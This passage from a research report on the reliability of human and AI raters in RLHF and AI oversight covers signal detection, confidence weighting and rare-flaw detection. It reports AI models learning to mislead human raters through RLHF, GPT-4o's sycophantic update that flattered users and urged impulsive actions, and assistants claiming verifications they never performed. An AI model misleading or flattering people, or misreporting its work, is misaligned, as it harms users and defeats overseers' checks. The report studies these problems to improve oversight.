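Raters also made confident mistakes more often. On the stories, they more often called a wrong answer right with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75%. But the payments make these figures hard to interpret. For programs, a verdict at 100% confidence paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. Claiming certainty therefore had the highest expected pay for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. A rater guessing at random could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from saying "unsure". For stories, stated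 confidence did not affect the pay for a correct verdict, so raters had no financial reason to choose carefully between 75% and 100%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. They also counted "unsure" as a rejection, so raters who only became less willing to say "unsure" would appear to approve more.

### Was the training realistic?

The most serious criticism of the study comes from Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. They found that the code cut the stories so short during training that, in GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code did not give the reward models the story at all. When they reran the original training, the models learned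 to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the arena-vote experiment with a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. In another run, they kept their other changes but again cut the story short for the model and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning accounts for part of the difference.

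Wen and colleagues' reply appears with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that many developers have to shorten inputs to save computing power, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended.

The critique did not repeat the human study, so it does not change the finding that people approved more of the trained models' errors. It undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, but it covers only one of the three experiments in full. The code shortened about a third of the programming problems too, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect in that experiment.

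The two sets of results fit the γ/β formula well. Without the story, a reward model has almost no sensitivity to whether an answer is right (its β for correctness is close to zero), so a persuasive style can dominate the reward. Giving it the story raises β and makes honest answers the easier way to score highly. The same risk should arise wherever raters cannot check what they are judging, even if the code has no bugs.

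### Weighting labels by confidence

A developer might try to reduce errors by giving confident labels more weight. If raters' errors are independent and their confidence is accurate, the best weight for a label is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the stated confidence. This weight is 0 at 50% confidence, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. A rater who guesses but claims 90% confidence therefore outweighs two raters combined who are right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence.

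The effect on training depends on who is overconfident. Suppose 70% of labels come from raters who are right 75% of the time and say 75%, and the rest come from guessers. By the same approximation as before, the number of labels needed changes as follows:

| What the guessers say | Labels needed, compared with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% fewer |
| 75% | The same |
| 90% | 90% more |

If all raters are equally accurate and half the labels get double weight for no good reason, only about 11% more labels are needed to compensate. Uninformative confidence is therefore a minor problem when it is spread evenly across raters, but a serious one when the raters who guess are the most confident.

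Weighting by confidence can also strengthen a bias that raters share. If raters say 90% when they choose the longer output and 70% when they choose the shorter one, whatever the quality, the weighting adds ln(2.20/0.85), or 0.95, to γ. With a β of 1, a bias toward longer outputs equivalent to 0.3 units of quality grows to 1.25 units. This is a realistic concern, as Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it.

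Some developers might instead use raters' confidence to set a margin, training the reward model to minimise −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected − margin). With a larger margin, the gap between the two rewards must be larger to reach the same loss. When the rewards are equal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.50 with no margin and 0.88 with a margin of 2. A confident guess therefore trains the reward model to score one output much higher, even though the rater did not know which was better.

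Only one recent training study directly tested raters' stated confidence, and its result was modest. When Huang and colleagues dropped the comparisons that raters were least confident about from MultiPref, the Llama model's score rose on one benchmark, as described earlier. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 36.1%. Because dropping comparisons also leaves less training data, we cannot tell from such small changes whether the raters' confidence was informative.

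Their own method gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, but most of its benefit seems to come from inferring better labels. Weighting by agreement without inferring labels left the model slightly worse than ordinary training did (42.5% against 43.7% on Arena-Hard). The inferred labels turned 29% of MultiPref comparisons into ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and the researchers removed ties before training, so part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs. On the HelpSteer2 data, one training method cut a Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability weighting, the score fell only to 26.1%.

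Asking raters to explain their choices may not identify weak preferences either, because people can write fluent justifications for choices they didn't make. In Wu's study, 50 people chose between AI responses and then wrote a justification. On 20% of trials, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials, and their justifications were as long and took as much time to write as genuine ones. One person had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet. This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary projects record the original choice.

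Using vote shares avoids having to ask raters how confident they are. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to predict what share of raters would prefer each response. They compared training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each to training on 50,000 prompts with one label each, where they used the Brier score to reward accurate probabilities. One model agreed with the majority 83% of the time with ten labels per prompt and 87% with one, so covering more prompts seemed to be the better use of a fixed number of labels. However, the training methods also differed, and the labels came from an AI model playing various people. A judge trained this way also inherits errors that raters share. If 70% of people prefer a wrong answer, a perfectly calibrated judge will predict that 70% prefer it.

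### Giving each rater a separate reliability

A reward model can instead estimate a separate β for each rater, using the models of rater ability described earlier. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, several studies do this, but a single number per rater assumes that each rater is equally reliable in every context. Newer work lets β vary with the type of task or the rater's background. *PEBS* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who may not resemble any real person. *PEBS* adjusts the reward's scale and offset for each rater and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, as the hierarchical model in the section on guessing does for d′.

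These methods handle random error well because they give careful raters more weight. Their effect on shared bias depends on how β enters the formula. In the usual version, σ(β × reward difference), β multiplies quality and tone alike if tone is already part of the reward. The model can then learn that some raters are noisier, but γ/β, the weight on tone relative to quality, stays the same. Separating quality from tone requires information from outside the labels, such as gold labels for a sample of pairs in which the better output sounds less confident. Without such information, a rater who resists the common bias will look noisy, as in the Dawid–Skene model.

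Raters' biases can also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that changes in raters' state during annotation may distort their labels, and that this distortion may carry over to the trained model. If the same conditions affect many raters at once, a fixed β for each rater will not remove the error.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time.

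The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the formula, the company had probably given more influence to ratings with a high γ/β for agreeableness. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because users may share the mistaken beliefs in their prompts. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, and says the model's memory of past conversations may have contributed in some cases.

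OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they would tend to reward the same agreeableness that training had rewarded. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and allow such concerns to block a release even when user trials look good.

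## Designing human review around measured ability

Flaws are usually far more common in a test of raters than in their actual work. People behave differently when flaws are rare, so a good score on a balanced test may poorly predict how many flaws a rater will catch on the job.

### When flaws are rare

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this research. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

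*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of rare and more common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (c) was 1.80 standard deviations higher, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Sensitivity (d′) hardly differed (0.13 standard deviations, not significant). Experience did not reliably protect professional screeners and radiologists from this effect. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

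Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flaws on a balanced test and wrongly rejects 20% of sound outputs. If c then rises by 0.8 on the job and d′ stays at 1.68, the reviewer will catch 52% of flaws and reject 5% of sound outputs. According to the formula for the best criterion, c should shift in this direction if both errors are equally bad. The shift becomes a problem when a missed flaw is much worse than a false alarm.

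*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. Lapses of attention can look partly like a criterion shift. If a reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% starts accepting 30% of outputs without reading them, those rates fall to 63% and 7%. The criterion c rises from 0 to 0.57, but sensitivity d′ also falls, from 2.56 to 1.81. Remedies for lapses, such as shorter sessions, would therefore differ from remedies for a strict criterion.

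No published experiment seems to have varied how often AI outputs are flawed and measured the effect on human reviewers' d′ and c. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They encountered just one in a session, so rarity may have contributed to the low rate, but a single hit rate isn't enough to estimate by how much.

### Planting flaws in real work

Because real threats are rare, airports use software that inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then gives the screener feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

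That figure may overstate the screeners' ability, because some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, 34% appeared to contain an artifact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for images of bags. Planting errors in AI outputs could also overstate reviewers' ability if the inserted sentences don't match the style around them.

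Planted items can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones, and added screens that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment with 32 people, the hit rate on the ordinary screens rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity improved, but a criterion shift could also explain the whole gain, because false alarms were around 1% and a rise to 1.8% would be enough. Eye tracking gives better support for their conclusion, since people looked at the target more often with the added screens.

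The gain was also narrow. In another experiment, people searched for two letters but only one of them appeared on the planted screens, and detection of the other did not improve. By analogy, planting invented citations in AI outputs might not help reviewers catch reasoning errors. Planting also adds to the workload, as a quarter of the screens in the eye-tracking experiment were planted.

Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms, as a criterion shift would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

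### What feedback, time and training change

Telling reviewers the right answer after every judgement may make the prevalence effect worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies with such feedback than in studies without it. When flaws are rare, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, so reviewers learn not to expect flaws.

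A developer can shift raters' criterion by choosing which items get feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* with 290 people who labelled images of white blood cells on a crowdsourcing platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images for everyone, but the share among images with feedback was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Participants who got feedback at the 20% rate missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and had a false-alarm rate of 10% to 15%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion c of about 0.4. At the 50% rate, misses fell and false alarms rose, so balanced feedback mainly moved the criterion.

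Some participants gave probabilities, scored with the quadratic rule, instead of yes-or-no answers. Individually, they missed about as many cancerous cells as those who answered yes or no. But when Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's answers, the probabilities produced far fewer misses than the yes-or-no votes, which missed 28% of cancerous cells. The averaged probabilities did better because they kept information that yes-or-no votes discard.

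The researchers got the largest improvement by correcting the probabilities afterwards, first for each person and then for the group, with the formula

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β.

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one, and the analyst estimates α and β from images with known answers. Correcting only the individuals' answers led to more misses. Among images where the average of these corrected answers was between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters were cancerous, so a cutoff of 50% was far too high. The group correction fixed this, leaving a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. It didn't change which images ranked as more suspicious, so it changed only the criterion and required no change in the raters.

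More time helps if people use it to gather evidence. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make searchers more thorough, including a forced delay before responding and live feedback on which parts of the display they had missed. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little except more time and attention is likely to help. A second reader can also catch random misses. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking financial summaries caught none of the planted errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. These hit rates alone do not give a d′, and people may use extra lookups less well, as the online research in *Confirmation bias* showed.

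Breaking a task into steps has had limited success. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most similar to the target on every screen, whether or not the target was there, and this sharply reduced the prevalence effect. A reviewer of AI outputs could mark the claim most likely to be wrong. But someone must then decide whether it is wrong, and Becker and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the effect returned at that second step. The first step may still direct attention to the right claim.

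The best evidence that training raises d′ is for training with labelled examples. In Fischhoff and Slovic's handwriting task, accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 for people who saw the labels and 0.2 for those who did not, assuming no response bias. Training on items without flaws may also help. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports better sensitivity among novices who learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless objects. Such training could suit AI review, where new kinds of flaw keep appearing, but it has not yet been tested there.

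### Weighting votes by accuracy

Reviewers who differ in ability should not have equal votes. The weight given earlier for preference labels also suits their votes, with measured accuracy in place of stated confidence. It follows from Bayes' rule. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common and errors are independent, a rater who is right with probability *p* on both kinds multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by *p*/(1 − *p*), and the logarithms of these multipliers add up. Each vote therefore counts for

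ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, and one who guesses gets zero. Seven 55% raters must agree to outweigh one 80% rater. If a panel has one 80% rater and two 55% raters, majority voting is right 70% of the time, while weighted voting follows the best rater and is right 80% of the time.

Each rater's accuracy has to be measured on a test with gold labels, and small tests give extreme weights. A rater who gets 20 out of 20 right would have infinite weight, so the analyst should first pull each rater's score towards the group average, as hierarchical models do.

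Raters who lean towards accepting or rejecting need two weights. A rejection should add ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate) to the log-odds of a flaw, and an acceptance should add ln[(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)], which is normally negative. The earlier raters A and B have the same d′, but their votes mean different things:

| | Rater A (rejects readily) | Rater B (accepts readily) |
|---|---|---|
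| Weight of a rejection | +0.69 | +1.10 |
| Weight of an acceptance | −1.10 | −0.69 |

The total should start from the log-odds of a flaw before anyone votes, which is −2.94 if 5% of outputs are flawed. One rejection from B then raises the probability of a flaw to only 14%, and three rejections from independent raters like B raise it to 59%.

Two weights can also correct for a bias that all members of a panel share. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If these students raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cells and erred independently, three "cancerous" votes out of seven would make cancer about 90% likely, but a majority vote would label the cell healthy. If their errors are correlated, the weights will still count the same evidence several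 times.

### Sending doubtful cases to an expert

A project might send low-confidence verdicts to an expert, which works to the extent that the rater is less confident when wrong than when right. The rater in the calibration section who used three confidence levels made 58 errors in 200 judgements, including 28 among the 80 given 60% confidence. If an expert who is right 95% of the time rejudges those 80, the total falls to 34 errors. Rejudging 80 verdicts chosen at random would leave about 39, so using this rater's confidence to choose them removes only about five more errors.

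Calibration affects where to set the confidence cutoff for consulting an expert. Suppose an error costs $50 and an expert's opinion costs $10. The expert is then worth consulting only if they are at least 20 percentage points more likely to be right than the rater. Now suppose a rater reports 80% confidence but is right in only 70% of such cases. Based on the reported confidence, an expert who is right 95% of the time would offer a gain of 15 points, which is too small. The actual gain is 25 points, so the expert is worth the money.

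Escalating low-confidence verdicts to an expert fails badly when some raters are confident but guessing. Suppose two raters each judge 100 outputs. One guesses, gets 50 wrong, and always reports 85% confidence. The other gets 25 wrong and always reports 75% confidence. If every verdict below 80% confidence goes to the expert, the expert corrects most of the second rater's errors but reviews none of the guesser's, so about 55 errors remain. Sending the guesser's verdicts to the expert instead would leave about 30, for the same amount of expert time.

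The cutoff should therefore be based on each rater's measured accuracy at a given confidence level, separately for each subject area. A project also needs to send the expert a random sample of outputs that raters judged with high confidence, since only these can reveal a rater who guesses with confidence. The expert should judge each output before seeing the first rater's verdict, because a suggested answer can sway experts too.

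### What automatic checks leave for people

When software can check an output, people should not repeat the check. A proof checker can verify that every step of a formal proof follows, and a test suite can verify that a program gives the expected results on particular inputs. People still have to judge whether the theorem states what its author meant to prove and whether the tests cover what users need. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects that passed the visible checks because those checks did not cover everything users needed.

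Automatic checks also make the remaining review work harder. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are flawed and tests catch 150 of those. Only 5.9% of the 850 programs that pass are flawed, which makes the prevalence effect more likely. The remaining flaws also differ from those the tests catch. If a reviewer would have caught 90% of the flaws that tests catch but only 30% of the others, the reviewer's hit rate drops from 75% to 30%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ drops from 1.96 to 0.76. A developer who adds automatic checks therefore needs to retest reviewers on outputs that pass those checks.

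### AI raters under the same measures

Measuring the false-alarm rate is as important for AI raters as for human ones, but many tests omit it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and found seven that no AI reviewer detected. Omissions were especially hard to detect. The study did not measure how often the reviewers objected to something sound.

An AI rater's rejection rate can depend heavily on its instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which one AI judge checked the same 100 clinical notes under two definitions of an error and measured error rates of 35.2% and 9.1%. It also cites a study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians found them in 6.2%. Without gold labels, either figure could be wrong.

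Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both rates for five AI overseers. Each overseer read a request for a restaurant, a set of customer reviews and an AI assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work, from nothing at all to a detailed list of checks. The most elaborate version claimed to have verified the very requirement that a wrong recommendation broke. Across all five overseers, the results were:

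| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.39 | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.99 | 0.50 | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the claimed verification | 1.00 | 0.60 | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts made some overseers reject more correct recommendations, but did not lead the overseers to accept errors. Qwen3-Next, the most susceptible, rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%, while two Claude models changed much less.

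Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion shifted while sensitivity stayed the same. The pooled figures fit this, but the evidence for individual overseers is weaker, because when an overseer catches every flaw, d′ depends heavily on the correction for perfect scores. With that correction, Qwen3-Next's d′ falls from about 2.2 to 0.7 as its false alarms rise. Its true sensitivity may be higher, but finding out would require flaws of a different difficulty, because the distribution for flawed outputs can't be located from a test with no misses.

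The most common reason overseers gave for a false alarm was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, this complaint disappeared and Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rates fell to between 25% and 65%. Longer accounts still raised the false-alarm rates, possibly because each extra claim is one more that the overseer can't confirm.

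Whether a detailed account is worth including depends on how common errors are. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half the recommendations are wrong, it is worth including only when a miss is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% are wrong, that figure rises to about 285, assuming the same hit and false-alarm rates. The disproving review was always visible in this experiment, so a persuasive account might still lead reviewers to miss errors that take more work to find.

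Escalating cases by confidence would not have fixed Qwen3-Next's mistaken rejections, because its mean confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. For Gemma 3, the gap was 15.7 points, which is large enough to be useful.

### Advice with informative confidence

When an AI's confidence is informative, people can use it to decide when to overrule the AI. Li and Steyvers (2025), in a different paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. The researchers controlled how accurate the AI was and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

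| AI's accuracy | Type 2 area of AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people did about as well as if they had always followed the AI. When it was highly informative, they did much better than either they or the AI could alone. The 55%-accurate AI was then as helpful as the 66%-accurate one, because people knew when to ignore it.

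Participants could still have done better. If their errors and the AI's were independent, someone who followed the 66%-accurate AI whenever it was right, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have been right about 84% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant, which reviewers of real AI work seldom get to do.

In Li and Steyvers' model, even informative AI confidence doesn't help a reviewer who is guessing. That reviewer should follow the AI even when it is unsure, so only the AI's accuracy matters. A reviewer who guesses but feels certain would instead overrule the AI and lose the benefit of its advice. Reviewers can use the AI's confidence to choose which answers to check, but they need some ability of their own to improve on those answers.

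### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26(2) requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

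Like a warning about missed errors, awareness of automation bias may shift a reviewer's criterion without raising d′. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that automation bias is hard to prove, partly because the correct decision is often unknown, so there is no gold label. Planted errors have known answers, which makes them useful for compliance as well as for research.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Measuring d′ mostly tests the second condition. A reviewer with a high d′ still can't prevent harm if nobody acts on their rejections, or if a production target leaves them no time to read.

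The EU's data protection supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. A record of approvals does not show that outcomes improved, either. Someone who approves everything unread has a sensitivity (d′) of zero, but if the system made no errors that month, their record would match a perfect reviewer's.
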